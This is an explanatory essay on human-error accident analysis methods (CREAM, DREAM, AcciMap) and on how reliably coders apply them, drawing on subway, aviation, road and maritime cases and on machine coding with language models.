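At about 6:12 on a June morning, a train on the J line was climbing from Brooklyn towards the Williamsburg Bridge. On the bridge, an M train had stopped at a red signal behind a work train. The J train's operator did not slow down for a yellow signal or stop at the red one after it, and the train ran into the back of the M train. The J train's operator died, and hospitals treated 67 passengers and two emergency responders, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the president of New York City Transit.

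The NTSB found that the automatic brake worked, although Baxter's retelling of Hollnagel's analysis says it "appeared not to work". As the train passed the red signal at 34 to 36 miles per hour, an arm on the track triggered the emergency brakes. The train was too close to the one ahead to stop in time, and hit it about seven seconds later. An analyst who believed the brake had failed would search for causes of an equipment failure.

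#### Too far or too fast

Hollnagel preferred "distance, too far" to "speed, too fast", although a slower train might have stopped in time. The NTSB's findings support this choice better than his own argument does. As Massaiu pointed out, an error mode is a departure from some standard. The red signal set a clear standard for distance, but there was no comparable standard for speed. New York City Transit had no speed limit on the approach to the bridge and allowed operators to go as fast as the train could. The rule for a yellow signal required them to proceed with caution and be prepared to stop, but it specified no speed.

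An analyst who starts from "too fast" will probably ask why the operator applied full power. Starting from "too far" also raises the question of what should have limited the distance, which leads to the signals. Hollnagel found that their placement depended on stopping distances calculated in 1918, which nobody had updated as the trains changed and traffic grew.

The date comes from Hollnagel's analysis, which the NTSB's letter supports in substance. Tests and surveys showed that most signal blocks in the system (the stretches of track between signals) were too short for a train to make an emergency stop. The NTSB called the collision "the result of a system design error", although it considered human error the immediate cause.

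Signal spacing is an odd cause for an operator's error, however, because it explains why the train reached the one ahead but not why the operator passed a red signal. Hollnagel's "too far" covers both the operator's action and the train's movement after the emergency brakes came on. An analyst who applied the error mode only to the operator's action would have to record the spacing separately, as a reason the safety system failed to make up for the error. Hollnagel's choice stretches the category, but it keeps the signal spacing, the most useful finding, in the analysis.

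#### The other branches

The tree needs at least one more branch, because the 1918 calculation doesn't explain why the operator ignored two signals. The NTSB concluded that he was asleep, although nobody saw him sleeping and an off-duty colleague who boarded at one of the last stops thought he seemed alert. It inferred this because he did not respond to the signals after applying full power, and he did not try to leave his cab in the seven seconds after the emergency brakes came on, even though they make a distinctive noise.

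The operator was on his first night back at work after a weekend of sleeping at night. The NTSB's full accident report, *Collision Involving Two New York City Transit Subway Trains* (1996), estimates that he had slept about six hours or less in the previous 24. In CREAM's terms, he missed an observation because of fatigue, and the fatigue came from irregular working hours. The trace ends at a specific antecedent, "changing schedule".

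The M train's operator also made an error. The rules required operators who stopped at a red signal to radio the command centre immediately, and he didn't. If he had, the centre could have warned the J train's operator. The NTSB counted New York City Transit's weak enforcement of radio procedures as a contributing factor. The rule was confusing, because the instruction to call came straight after a procedure for driving past a red signal, so an operator who meant to wait could think he didn't need to call. Few of the operators and dispatchers investigators interviewed could list the correct steps.

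The table below combines these branches. Hollnagel chose the first error mode and traced it to the signal spacing. The remaining links, and the label "design failure", are a reconstruction from the NTSB's findings.

| Consequent | Antecedent | Evidence | Origin of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| J train: distance, too far | Design failure | Signals too close together for an emergency stop | Hollnagel's finding, reconstructed category |
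| J train: distance, too far | Observation missed | No response to the yellow or red signal | Reconstruction |
| Observation missed | Fatigue | No reaction to the emergency brakes, little recent sleep | Reconstruction |
| Fatigue | Irregular working hours | Night shift after a weekend of sleeping at night | Reconstruction |
| Irregular working hours | Changing schedule (specific) | First night back | Reconstruction |
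| M train: timing, omitted radio call | Inadequate procedure | Confusing rule, staff unsure of it | Reconstruction |

Investigators also blamed the train's poor braking, according to *Subway FAQ*, a reference page on the system's history. This may be the same cause as the short stopping distance, since whether a distance is too short depends on how strong the brakes are. New York City Transit responded to both by planning stronger brakes and posting speed limits where the distance was too short. An analyst who blamed the brakes might record an equipment failure, even though the brakes had worked as designed.

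### Testing the stop rule

The branch about signal spacing ends at "design failure". The tables list no specific antecedents for it, so the analyst can note "1918" but has no category for an outdated calculation. Baxter's version lists two forms of design failure, an inadequate working environment and an inadequate interface, but neither fits signals that are too close together very well.

An investigator would still want to know why nobody had recalculated the stopping distances in 77 years. The NTSB reported that New York City Transit's officials described the system as safe when operators obeyed the rules, and that operator error had caused seven accidents in the five years before the collision, killing five people and injuring more than 300. The officials' belief that obeying the rules was enough might explain why they did not treat the stopping distances as urgent.

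The closest category for this is "management problem", which in Baxter's tables covers unclear duties, unclear responsibilities and a poorly defined line of command. None of these describes managers who relied too heavily on their operators. The tables also list no specific antecedents for this category, so the branch ends there, although the investigators had evidence to take it further. The radio branch has the same problem. It ends at "inadequate procedure", which also has no specific antecedents in the tables, even though New York City Transit had already tried and failed to clarify the rule with a special bulletin.

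Baxter's codes make this hard to notice. A code ends with an S and a number when the branch ends at a specific antecedent, and with the general category when the analyst finds no further antecedent. The branch about signal spacing would be EM4-OR4, where OR4 means design failure. It would have the same code if the tables had offered a dozen causes of design failure and the investigators had found no evidence for any of them. Someone who later counted these codes could easily conclude that the causes went no further back than design failure. Recording why each branch ended would prevent this and take very little work.

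A specific antecedent can also end a branch too soon. Fatigue is only an indirect antecedent of a missed observation, so an analyst who follows the recommended order will consider inattention first. One specific antecedent of inattention is "temporary incapacitation", which fairly describes being asleep. An analyst who chose it would have to end the branch there and might never reach the change of schedule.

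The difference affects the remedy. New York City Transit had reprimanded this operator in 1989 for sleeping on duty, which is a natural response if the analysis stops at the fact that he fell asleep. The NTSB considered punishment ineffective against a physiological condition. It recommended training about fatigue and suggested allowing planned naps during long breaks, citing a study in which pilots who slept for an average of 26 minutes in the cockpit stayed more alert than those who did not.

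The stop rule is useful because every investigation has to end somewhere, and without a rule it tends to end at the person closest to the accident, as Woods and Cook observed. Hollnagel's search went well past the operator. A written rule also lets other people check whether the analyst stopped too early. But where a branch ends depends on how many causes Hollnagel happened to list, and he listed the fewest in the parts of the scheme where the subway analysis most needed them.

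An investigator could instead continue until they reach something an organisation can change. The NTSB's suggestions included moving signals further apart, setting speed limits and installing more signals that stop trains if they arrive too soon. But the causes may go back further. According to Second Avenue Sagas (2018), a blog about New York transit, the system's new president, Andy Byford, acknowledged that signal changes after the 1995 crash had "undoubtedly had an impact on subway capacity". Closely spaced signals had allowed the subway to run more trains, which gave its managers a reason to leave them where they were.

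## Finding patterns across many accidents

A single tree can explain one late descent or one subway collision, but it can't show whether the same causes recur in other accidents. To find that out, analysts have to code many cases with the same tables and compare the results. They can then count whole sequences of causes as well as separate categories. Researchers have done this for aircraft, car and ship accidents. Another group coded major industrial accidents with CREAM's categories but without its links, and comparing their work with the other studies gives some idea of how useful the links are.

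### Recurring sequences in pilots' reports

The late descent in report 326750 was one of 493 incidents that Baxter coded. He chose reports by experienced pilots, from January 1996 to April 1997, in which the crew wrongly believed that all was normal. For example, a crew might think they were still climbing to their assigned altitude after they had flown through it. Most of the incidents had one error mode, but 15 had two and one had three.

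| Error mode | Number |
|---|---|
| Distance | 169 |
| Timing or duration | 128 |
| Sequence | 97 |
| Wrong object | 69 |
| Direction | 30 |
| Speed | 17 |
| Force | 0 |
| Total | 510 |

Distance comes first partly because Baxter widened the category to include climbing or descending too far. American pilots also have a reason to report these errors, because reporting an altitude deviation protects them from penalties if it wasn't deliberate. The count for force is zero because a pilot who pulls too hard on the controls notices the aircraft's response and corrects it at once, so there is nothing to report. The figures therefore depend on which errors pilots report at least as much as on which errors they make.

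Baxter changed the tables as he went along. He added four general consequents and 36 specific ones, bringing the totals to 60 general (apparently including the error modes) and 160 specific. He added a specific antecedent only if it had come up in an incident report or in the aviation literature, and a new link only if the tables had no suitable one. Some entries, such as "radio frequency congestion" and "rushed pre-flight routine", clearly come from flying. He needed few new general categories, which suggests that Hollnagel's carried over fairly well from nuclear plants to cockpits, although an analyst who starts from an existing scheme will tend to fit cases into it.

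He then looked for repeated sequences, meaning complete paths from an error mode to the end of a branch. He sorted the incidents by what the crew had wrongly believed, and analysed the 11 beliefs that had each produced at least 20 sequences, 513 in total. In 106 of these, about a fifth, the crew missed an observation because a competing task had distracted them.

Most of these competing tasks were a legitimate part of flying the aircraft, such as running a checklist, looking out for other traffic or listening to the recorded information for the next airport. Telling pilots to avoid distractions would therefore help little. An airline could do more by changing when crews do these tasks, or by making one pilot responsible for watching the altitude while the other does them.

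Among the crews who thought they were still climbing to their altitude, 32 of the 50 sequences contained a missed observation and 33 contained a distraction. In 26, the distraction led to the missed observation. Among the crews who had tuned their navigation radio to the wrong beacon, 15 of the 33 sequences contained a missed observation and 14 contained a distraction, but the two were linked in only nine. These links show that removing distractions would probably help the first group more than the second. The separate counts would not have shown this, because both categories are common in both groups.

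#### Leaving the gate too early

The clearest result came from twelve reports of crews who wrongly believed that the ground crew had cleared them to push back from the gate. Baxter found 21 sequences in these reports. In 20 of them the error mode was an action taken too early, and 11 of the 21 included a communication failure.

The pilots can talk to the ground crew through a headset plugged into the aircraft, but the ground crew unplug it before the end and give the final clearance by hand signal. Nothing in the cockpit records whether they have given it, so a pilot who misreads a gesture, or expects one and wrongly thinks they have seen it, cannot check it against an instrument.

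The causes further back in the sequences varied more. Of the 21 complete sequences, 17 were unique and the other four formed two identical pairs. In one pair, the communication failed because the pilots heard or saw what they expected. In the other, an earlier omission led directly to the early push-back. An airline could reasonably conclude that it needs a clearer signal, but it couldn't tell from these reports which cause of communication failure to tackle first. The sequences also aren't all independent evidence, since they come from only 12 incidents.

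Crews who wrongly thought they had clearance to land had a similar problem, because the cockpit has no indicator for that clearance either. Many had forgotten to change radio frequency and call the tower. Baxter mentions that some crews remind themselves they have received clearance by switching on a lamp they wouldn't otherwise use at that point in the flight.

#### How similar are two trees?

Baxter also combined the sequences for each mistaken belief into a tree and measured how much the trees had in common. His simplest measure was

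similarity = sequences found in both trees ÷ different sequences found in either tree.

If two trees each contain ten different sequences and share two, they contain 18 different ones between them, so their similarity is 2/18, or about 0.11. Identical trees score 1. The 11 trees made 55 pairs, of which 45 scored below 0.1. The most similar pair, with a score between 0.2 and 0.3, was the trees for climbing to an altitude and descending to one. Adjusting for tree size and sequence length made little difference.

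Baxter took the low scores as a sign that his types of mistaken belief were distinct, but they are weak evidence because so many sequences occurred only once. Two random halves of the push-back sequences would also have very little in common. Interpreting a low score would require such a comparison within a single type.

The scores can also be too high, because the same code can cover different events. A distracted crew may taxi too far after missing a sign beside the taxiway, or climb too far after missing a reading on the altimeter. Both events get the same sequence, although the first may call for better signs and the second for a better alarm.

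### From one car crash to a combined chart

Road researchers compare accidents by drawing each one as a chart and laying the charts on top of one another. Their version of CREAM, the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method (DREAM), began as a master's thesis in 2002. Fagerlind, Bjorkman and colleagues describe in *Development of an In-depth European Accident Causation Database* how SafetyNet, a European Union project, adapted it for use in several countries. That experience led to a revised version, DREAM 3.0, in 2008. The team also tested whether coders agreed and reviewed the evidence for the links.

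DREAM 3.0 has six error modes instead of eight: timing, speed, distance, direction, force and object. It has none for sequence, presumably because driving rarely follows a fixed list of steps, so analysts no longer have to decide whether an omitted action is an error of timing or of sequence. The causes now include the weather, the state of the road, objects that block the driver's view, and the design of roads and vehicles.

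The SafetyNet database contains 1,006 accidents in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, involving 1,833 vehicles and 2,428 road users. In most cases investigators went to the scene soon after the crash, and they interviewed the people involved where they could. They analysed each vehicle separately, so a collision between two cars produced two charts.

#### The curve

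Fagerlind and colleagues give the example of a single-car accident. A 19-year-old man who had held a licence for a year was driving above the 70 km/h limit. He entered a sharp curve with an incorrect camber (the sideways slope of the road) and gravel on the surface. The car skidded, he failed to regain control, and it ended up on its roof in a ditch. He was not tired, distracted or drunk, and the car, an older Volvo, was in good condition.

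The error mode is "speed, too high". The chart connects it to seven contributing factors, which fall into three strands.

| Strand | Factors, working back from the crash | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Misjudgement of situation, overestimation of skills, insufficient skills or knowledge | Entered a sharp curve above the limit after one year of driving |
| Road surface | Reduced friction, inadequate road maintenance | Gravel on the curve |
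| Road shape | Inadequate road geometry, inadequate road design | Incorrect camber |

A police report might well have correctly attributed this crash to speeding. But whether a speed is too high depends on the curve, and this one had less grip than usual and sloped the wrong way. The chart suggests two remedies besides getting young men to slow down. The road authority could clear the gravel and rebuild the curve, and both would also help other drivers.

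The evidence is better for some factors than for others. Investigators can photograph gravel, but they have to infer from the driver's age, inexperience and speed that he overestimated his skills. He may have known that he was taking a risk. The two factors look equally certain on the chart.

#### Laying charts over one another

To find a common pattern, analysts choose a group of similar cases and combine their charts. Each factor appears once in the combined chart, with a count of the cases that include it. Links can be counted the same way. Suppose three drivers all went too fast because they misjudged the situation. Two had overestimated their skills, and the third had not noticed a slippery surface. The combined chart has a count of three for "misjudgement of situation", two for "overestimation of skills" and one for "reduced friction".

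The patterns found depend on which cases are grouped together. The SafetyNet team grouped vehicles by how they were moving when the trouble began, instead of by the type of crash. In a head-on collision, one car may have drifted across the centre line while the other stayed in its lane. The two drivers had very different problems, so their charts belong in different groups. Of the vehicles the team sorted, 361 had left their lane, 557 had met something while staying in their lane, and 537 had crossed another vehicle's path. A further 369, in accidents involving pedestrians or cyclists, formed a separate group. The team was still working on the combined charts when Fagerlind and colleagues wrote their account, so they could illustrate the technique but not yet report the patterns for each group.

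A combined chart can show causal paths that occurred in none of the original accidents. For example, one driver's night shift might lead to fatigue and then a missed signal, while another driver's long journey leads to fatigue and then late braking. Both charts contain "fatigue", so they join there. The combined chart then has a path from the night shift through fatigue to late braking, although this happened to neither driver. Longer paths produce more of these artificial combinations. Anyone who finds a striking path on a combined chart should therefore check how many of the original charts contain all of it. Baxter's count of complete sequences avoids this problem, but many of the sequences it finds occur only once.

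### Fatigue in collisions and groundings

Akhtar and Utne, in *Common patterns in aggregated accident analysis charts from human fatigue-related groundings* (2014), applied the same technique to ships. They started with 176 British and Norwegian accident reports and selected 33 fatigue-related cases from 1999 to 2011 (16 collisions and 17 groundings). They kept Hollnagel's general tables and used the CREAM Navigator for the search. They then combined the collision charts and the grounding charts separately.

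| Factor | Collisions (16) | Groundings (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 16 | 16 |
| Irregular working hours | 15 | 12 |
| Communication failure | 11 | 4 |
| Observation missed | 9 | 15 |
| Wrong direction | 8 | 14 |
| Inadequate procedure | 8 | 11 |
| Excessive demands | 1 | 10 |

In a typical grounding, a tired officer was alone on the bridge at night, in calm weather and good visibility, and either missed a turn or fell asleep. All but one of the groundings happened between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The collisions were more complicated and mostly happened in the daytime or evening. The crews had usually seen each other's ships, but they misjudged the situation, turned too late, and often said nothing to one another until it was too late to help. A shipping company might start preventing groundings by making sure a second person keeps lookout. To prevent collisions, it would also have to get junior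 officers to speak up when the captain or pilot makes a mistake.

The links also help distinguish factors that influence each other from factors that merely occur together. Fatigue and inadequate procedures both contributed to missed observations, but Akhtar and Utne found no strong direct link between the two. Fatigue was present in nearly every case, so it inevitably occurred together with inadequate procedures. A researcher with only a list of factors for each accident might have suspected that tired crews were neglecting their procedures, or that bad procedures were tiring the crews.

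Some of the results follow from how Akhtar and Utne chose the cases. They counted an accident as fatigue-related if the investigators suspected fatigue, or if at least two known fatigue factors were present. These factors included shift work and work schedules, so it is no surprise that 27 of the 33 cases involved irregular working hours. This figure can't show how often such hours lead to accidents at sea, which would require knowing how many crews work the same hours without an accident.

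The 16 "collisions" appear to be 16 ships in 13 collisions, because the list of ships includes three pairs that share an investigation report, such as the *Hyundai Dominion* and the *Sky Hope*. Coding each ship separately is reasonable, and SafetyNet did the same with cars, but two ships that failed to communicate with each other may have added two communication failures to the total.

The study also exposed gaps in the tables. The officer in charge had fallen asleep in about 40% of the accidents and was under the influence of alcohol in about 21%. Akhtar and Utne found no category for either, so they reported both outside the charts. Baxter had added entries when he found such gaps. Akhtar and Utne recommended a maritime version of the tables but did not make one for this study.

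In one grounding, the search missed fatigue because the analysts' earlier choices had led them to a part of the network where "fatigue" was not available as an antecedent. They noticed the omission only because they had selected the case for fatigue. One omission in 33 cases is not many, but most of the other factors had no such check, so similar omissions could have gone unnoticed.

Akhtar and Utne connected the factors with plain lines instead of arrows because they regarded the links as relationships, not necessarily causes. This is sensible, since the order of two factors can differ from one accident to the next. But they still made some claims about direction. For instance, they wrote that inadequate procedures may lead to communication failures and not the other way round. It is hard to recommend a remedy without claiming a direction, and such a claim needs evidence from the individual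 accidents.

### Major accidents as rows in a spreadsheet

The Multi-Attribute Technological Accidents Dataset, or MATA-D (Moura, Beer and colleagues, 2017), is the largest collection of industrial accidents coded with CREAM's categories, but it doesn't record links between those categories. It covers 238 major accidents in industries such as oil refining, chemicals and aviation. The team had coded 200 of them by 2014 and made the full collection public in *Multi-Attribute Technological Accidents Dataset (MATA-D)* (Neves-Moura, Beer and colleagues, 2020).

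*README MATA D*, by Moura, Beer and colleagues, describes a spreadsheet with a row for each accident and a column for each CREAM category. A 1 means that the coders found that factor in the accident's investigation report. The 53 columns cover the four groups of error modes and the 49 general consequents.

The team never recorded any links in this dataset. The official investigators had already looked for the causes, so the team saw no need to repeat the search with Hollnagel's method. Instead, they read each report and translated its findings into his categories.

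One reason for this approach is that major accidents are rare, so a researcher who wants enough of them has to combine industries that use different technical terms. Moura and colleagues point out that some newer accident models need information that investigators would have to collect specially, so building a dataset based on one of them might take many years. Researchers can take a list of factors from old reports immediately. Rows of equal length also suit standard mathematical methods.

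One of these is the self-organising map, which Moura and colleagues used to turn the 53 columns into a flat picture. The program starts with a grid of cells, each holding 53 numbers. It takes one accident, finds the cell whose numbers are closest to that accident's row, and moves the numbers in that cell and its neighbours slightly towards the row. After many repetitions, accidents with similar factors end up close together on the grid, although nobody tells the program which groups to look for. The team wanted pictures that people outside the field could understand. They later used the patterns to write a checklist for whether a risk assessment had considered the factors that occur in real disasters.

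Moura and colleagues say they study the interfaces among contributing factors instead of looking for root causes in a chain. But in this dataset, an interface can only mean that two factors occurred in the same accident. The map can group accidents that involved both fatigue and poor communication, but it can't show whether the two were causally related.

### What the rows leave out

Design failure was the most common factor in the first 200 accidents, at 62%. The team noted that 69% of the accidents with an erroneous action also involved a design failure, and concluded that designers should test their systems against human error. That is good advice, but the 69% supports it less than it seems to, because design failure was also common in accidents without an erroneous action. It was a factor in 69 of the 100 accidents with an erroneous action and 55 of the 100 without, a difference of 14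 percentage points that may be real.

Even where both factors were present, they may have been unrelated. In the Houston ammonia accident, the coders recorded the failure to reopen a valve as an erroneous action. They also recorded a design failure involving the alarms, because spray from the automatic water system and ammonia vapour kept people from reaching an alarm box. That happened after the release had begun, so it can't have caused anyone to forget the valve the day before. A tree would show no link between the alarm and the valve, but the spreadsheet still counts the accident as one in which a design failure accompanied an erroneous action.

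The same row can represent many different trees. Suppose an accident has one error mode, "too late", and three causes: fatigue, a missed observation and a communication failure. Fatigue may have led to the missed observation, while the communication failure delayed the action separately. Or fatigue may have led to the communication failure, which led to the missed observation, which delayed the action. If each cause leads to exactly one effect, there are 16 possible trees. In general, *n* factors can form *n*^(*n*−2) trees (Cayley's formula), so the 11 factors recorded in the Houston accident can form more than two billion. CREAM's link tables would exclude most of them, but the evidence may not support every link the tables permit.

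If two operators each miss an observation for different reasons, the row still contains a single 1 for missed observations. The row also doesn't show whether a factor helped cause the accident or made the consequences worse, as the alarm's position did in Houston.

The zeros are harder to interpret than the ones, because a zero can mean either that a factor was absent or that nobody knows whether it was present. Only 2% of the first 200 accidents have a 1 for fatigue, and only one accident has a 1 for inattention. Workers in refineries and chemical plants are very unlikely to be tired or inattentive so rarely. The investigators probably did not look into it or had no evidence either way. The Houston report gave no reason for the failure to reopen the valve, so all the personal factors that might have explained it are zero. This ambiguity also affects the maps, because with the usual measure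 of distance, two accidents become more similar when they share a zero as well as when they share a one.

The drawback of trees is that they need a lot of data. Most of Baxter's push-back sequences occurred only once, even though he was comparing similar incidents within a single industry. With 238 very different disasters, complete sequences would hardly ever repeat. A researcher would probably have to count single links instead, such as fatigue leading to a missed observation, which would still preserve more information than the rows do.

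Storing the trees would have little downside, since anyone can turn a tree into a row but not the reverse. Baxter thought any incident database should above all keep the details of each case, so that later researchers could classify them differently. MATA-D partly allows this, because at least 98 of its 238 investigation reports are publicly available and someone could go back to them to add the links.

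### Coding reports by machine

Recoding even 98 long reports by hand would be slow. Baxter estimated that it takes weeks to learn enough to code even pilots' short reports. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models for parts of this work. The 2024 survey *A New Era in Human Factors Engineering* describes studies that tested how well such models summarise accident narratives and identify the human factors in them. In one study, researchers used ChatGPT for both tasks.

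A program can list an accident's human factors quickly, but the list, like a row in MATA-D, does not record how they are linked. *Towards Safer Operations* (2023) comes a little closer to recording links. It presents a dataset of high-pressure gas incidents, built with the help of experts, for training and testing such programs. Annotators marked the passages in each report that described causes and effects, including leaks, damage and injuries. Unlike the rows of MATA-D, this dataset keeps the wording that supports each label, so a later reader can check the label.

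The same dataset also gives each incident general attributes, such as the type of cause, and measures how similar two incidents are by counting the attributes they share. One type of cause is "human factor", a label given to 598 incidents. A program that assigned this label perfectly would be no more help to a plant manager than "pilot error" was to the designers of the B-17. To produce a CREAM tree, a program would have to choose a cause for each effect, find the passage that supports the connection, and stop when the report contains no more evidence. The link tables could limit its choices, as Baxter's software limited his, but they could not be used to check whether the report's writer had got the cause right.

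## Whether analysts agree and whether the links are true

Counts of causes across many accidents are reliable only if the coding behind them is. Suppose two analysts read about a driver who went through a red light after a night shift. Both record fatigue and a missed observation, but one thinks the fatigue made the driver miss the signal, while the other thinks it only delayed the braking. They have chosen the same categories but linked them differently. If they had drawn the same chain, they could still both be wrong, for example if the driver missed the signal because of a phone. And if tired drivers missed signals no more often than rested drivers, that link shouldn't be in the tables.

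Researchers can test whether coders choose the same categories, whether they connect them in the same way, and whether the connections in the tables are real. Most tests so far have examined only the choice of categories.

### Seven coders and four crashes

In *The intercoder agreement when using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method* (Wallén Warner and Sandin, 2010), seven coders from different European countries analysed the same four accident scenarios with DREAM 3.0, the road version of CREAM. Agreement averaged 83% on causes (range 74% to 94%) and 78% on error modes (range 57% to 100%).

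The lowest figure, 57%, is four out of seven, so agreement is probably the share of coders who chose the most common category. This is a generous measure. If four coders choose "speed" and three choose "distance", the share is 57%, but only nine of the 21 possible pairs of coders agree, which is 43%.

The coders agreed no better on error modes than on causes. This is surprising because error modes are supposed to be observable, whereas an investigator usually has to infer a cause. One reason may be that someone else had already done much of the inferring. For example, the description of the young man who skidded on the curve states that he was not tired or distracted, so a coder only has to find the matching category. But the error modes for timing, speed and distance overlap, so a coder can't tell which to record even from a clear description of the crash.

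The difference may also be due to chance, because the sample is small. If each scenario called for one error mode, the seven coders made 28 choices in total, and changing a single choice would move the average by almost four percentage points. The gap between 78% and 83% is therefore too small to show that causes are easier to agree on. But the test doesn't support the assumption that coders will automatically agree on error modes, the visible side of the scheme.

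Fagerlind and colleagues concluded from an early version of these results that DREAM 3.0 was clear enough for use across Europe, but four scenarios are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. The test also doesn't apply directly to the SafetyNet database, because the investigators coded its accidents with an earlier version of the scheme. They held several review meetings during that work because people from different countries had interpreted some definitions differently. Fagerlind and colleagues considered agreement acceptable once the investigators had enough training.

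### Agreement by chance

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, and they will do so very often if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each chose answers at random but used each answer as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance.

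Suppose two analysts decide whether fatigue contributed to each of 100 accidents. The table compares a collection in which they rarely find fatigue with one in which they often do.

| | Fatigue rare | Fatigue common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 40 |
| Both say no | 90 | 52 |
| Only analyst A says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only analyst B says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 89% | 51% |
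| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the "rare" column, each analyst says yes six times. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.06 × 0.06 of the accidents and both say no in 0.94 × 0.94, for a total chance agreement of about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. Raw agreement is the same in both collections, but in the "rare" one, both analysts saw fatigue in only two of the ten accidents in which either did.

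Chance can't explain much of the agreement on DREAM's error modes unless one mode is very common. Two coders picking at random from six equally likely modes would agree about 17% of the time. Chance agreement matters much more when coders check a long list of causes and most are absent, as in MATA-D, the collection of major accidents coded with CREAM's own categories.

Morais, Yung and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of human errors and influencing factors*, trained a program on 85 of the investigation reports in that collection and held back another 21 to test it. The program learned which words tended to appear in reports that the human coder had given each category. Its coding of the test reports matched the human coding 86% of the time. A program that marked every category as absent would have scored 83% on the same reports, because an average accident in the collection has only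 about 7 of the 53 categories. The trained program found only 46% of the categories that the human coder had marked, and the team's counts give a kappa of about 0.44. Morais and colleagues recognised that agreement on absent categories inflates the score, and preferred a measure that ignores it.

A later version by Johnson, Morais and Patelli (2023), described in *AI Tools for Human Reliability Analysis*, did considerably better. It used a language model that takes the context of each word into account. It agreed with the human coding 91% of the time and found 77% of the factors the human coders had marked. They also tried it on the 2015 explosion aboard the *Cidade de São Mateus*, a Brazilian oil and gas production vessel, which killed nine workers. The human experts marked 18 factors and the program marked 16, 14 of them the same. The program missed four, including an inadequate procedure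 and social pressure, and added memory failure and inattention. Kappa for this accident works out at about 0.74.

These figures measure how well a program can imitate particular people. Johnson and colleagues had the same experts who coded the original collection code the explosion, to avoid variation between experts. That is reasonable for testing a program, but a test of CREAM's categories would have to measure that variation.

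### The same coder a year later

Baxter also avoided using a second coder, because one would first have needed weeks of training in aviation, human error, CREAM and his software. Instead, about 12 months after coding his pilots' reports, he coded 25 of them again and reached 94.5% agreement with his earlier choices.

It isn't clear what the 94.5% refers to. Baxter describes the measure as Cohen's kappa but reports it as a percentage of agreement. The figure can't be the share of the 25 reports that he coded identically, because 94.5% of 25 is not a whole number. If it is the share of individual codes that matched, whole chains would have matched less often. A chain of four codes would match only about 80% of the time, assuming a change at one step doesn't make a change at the next more likely.

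A low figure would have been informative, since a scheme that one person can't apply consistently is useless. But a high figure doesn't show that different analysts would agree. Baxter had extended the tables himself and had coded nearly 500 reports with them, so he had probably formed habits. Someone who tends to record "distraction" where another analyst would record "inattention" will do so again a year later, and score well. Baxter admitted that choosing an antecedent takes a good deal of judgement. He called his check a compromise and advised caution about the exact figure.

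### Drawing the same chain

Agreement also falls when coders have to match on every factor. Seacrist et al. compared two coders' analyses of road crashes in *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions*. The coders agreed on the critical factor in 73% of the crashes, but on the full set of contributing factors in only 24%. They typically differed by a single factor, which would hardly affect a count of common causes. In a chain, however, one different factor near the error mode can lead the rest of the search to a different table.

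Results for the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels, look more favourable. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014 and found that most reported acceptable agreement, with better results after more training. But some tests leave out the hardest part of the analysis, which is finding the causal factors and deciding how one led to another. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues asked 125 safety professionals only to classify 95 causal factors already picked out of accident reports.

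*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) includes a direct test of links, though with a different method, AcciMap. An analyst using AcciMap places the factors behind an accident on levels that run from the equipment up to the government, then draws lines between related factors. Thirty safety professionals analysed the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and repeated the analysis four weeks later. The researchers supplied a list of 37 factors, so participants only had to place and connect them. The comparison between analysts used ten of the more experienced participants.

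| | Placed on the same level | Drew the same link |
|---|---|---|
| Two different analysts | 57% | 27% |
| The same analyst a month later | 76% | 36% |

The percentages are typical hit rates. For links, the hit rate is the share of links in one analysis that also appear in the other. Most participants were new to the method and had an hour for each analysis, so practised teams might do better. But the analysts repeated barely a third of their own links after a month, even though they were working from the same factors. The same paper describes a study of AcciMap in healthcare by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), in which three teams analysed one case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links.

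An analyst with 37 factors can link them in 666 pairs, and AcciMap rules out very few of these. CREAM's tables rule out most of them, so analysts who use CREAM should agree more often. The paper on the Uber test similarly suggested adding standard categories to AcciMap, along with software that prompts the analyst with possible links. However, a short list of options also makes analysts agree when the right answer isn't on it. In one case from the study of ship groundings, the search missed fatigue because the tables did not list it at that point. A second analyst who followed the same path would have agreed with the first and missed fatigue too.

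The choice of method can matter more than the choice of analyst. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Jun, Waterson and Filho, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The causal factors overlapped by 38% when both analysts had used AcciMap, and by 65% when both had used STAMP, a more structured method for finding failures of control and feedback. Between an AcciMap analysis and a STAMP analysis, the overlap was as low as 8%. Two analysts trained in the same method may therefore agree largely because they were taught to look for the same things.

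### The evidence for the links

Hollnagel used his own expertise to choose CREAM's links, and the road researchers at first did much the same. In *Dream 3.0. Documentation of references supporting the links in the classification scheme*, Wallén Warner, Björklund and colleagues (2008) acknowledge that the links in earlier versions of DREAM were not based on published research. They set out to see how much support the literature offered.

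The team searched two databases for each cause, often adding words such as "traffic" or "accident", and narrowed the results by title and then by abstract. According to Fagerlind and colleagues, the team read about 185 texts closely, and 76 of these supported one or more links between causes. Most of the rest linked a cause to accidents, not to another cause. For example, a study might show that tired drivers crash more often without showing whether they miss signals, misjudge gaps or fall asleep, which an analyst needs to know to draw a chain of causes.

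The total of seventy-six texts doesn't show how many links have support, since dozens of the studies might concern the effects of fatigue and none the effects of poor road maintenance. The team was also looking for texts that supported the links. A search like this is more likely to find support for a link than evidence that a link is wrong or that the tables omit an important one.

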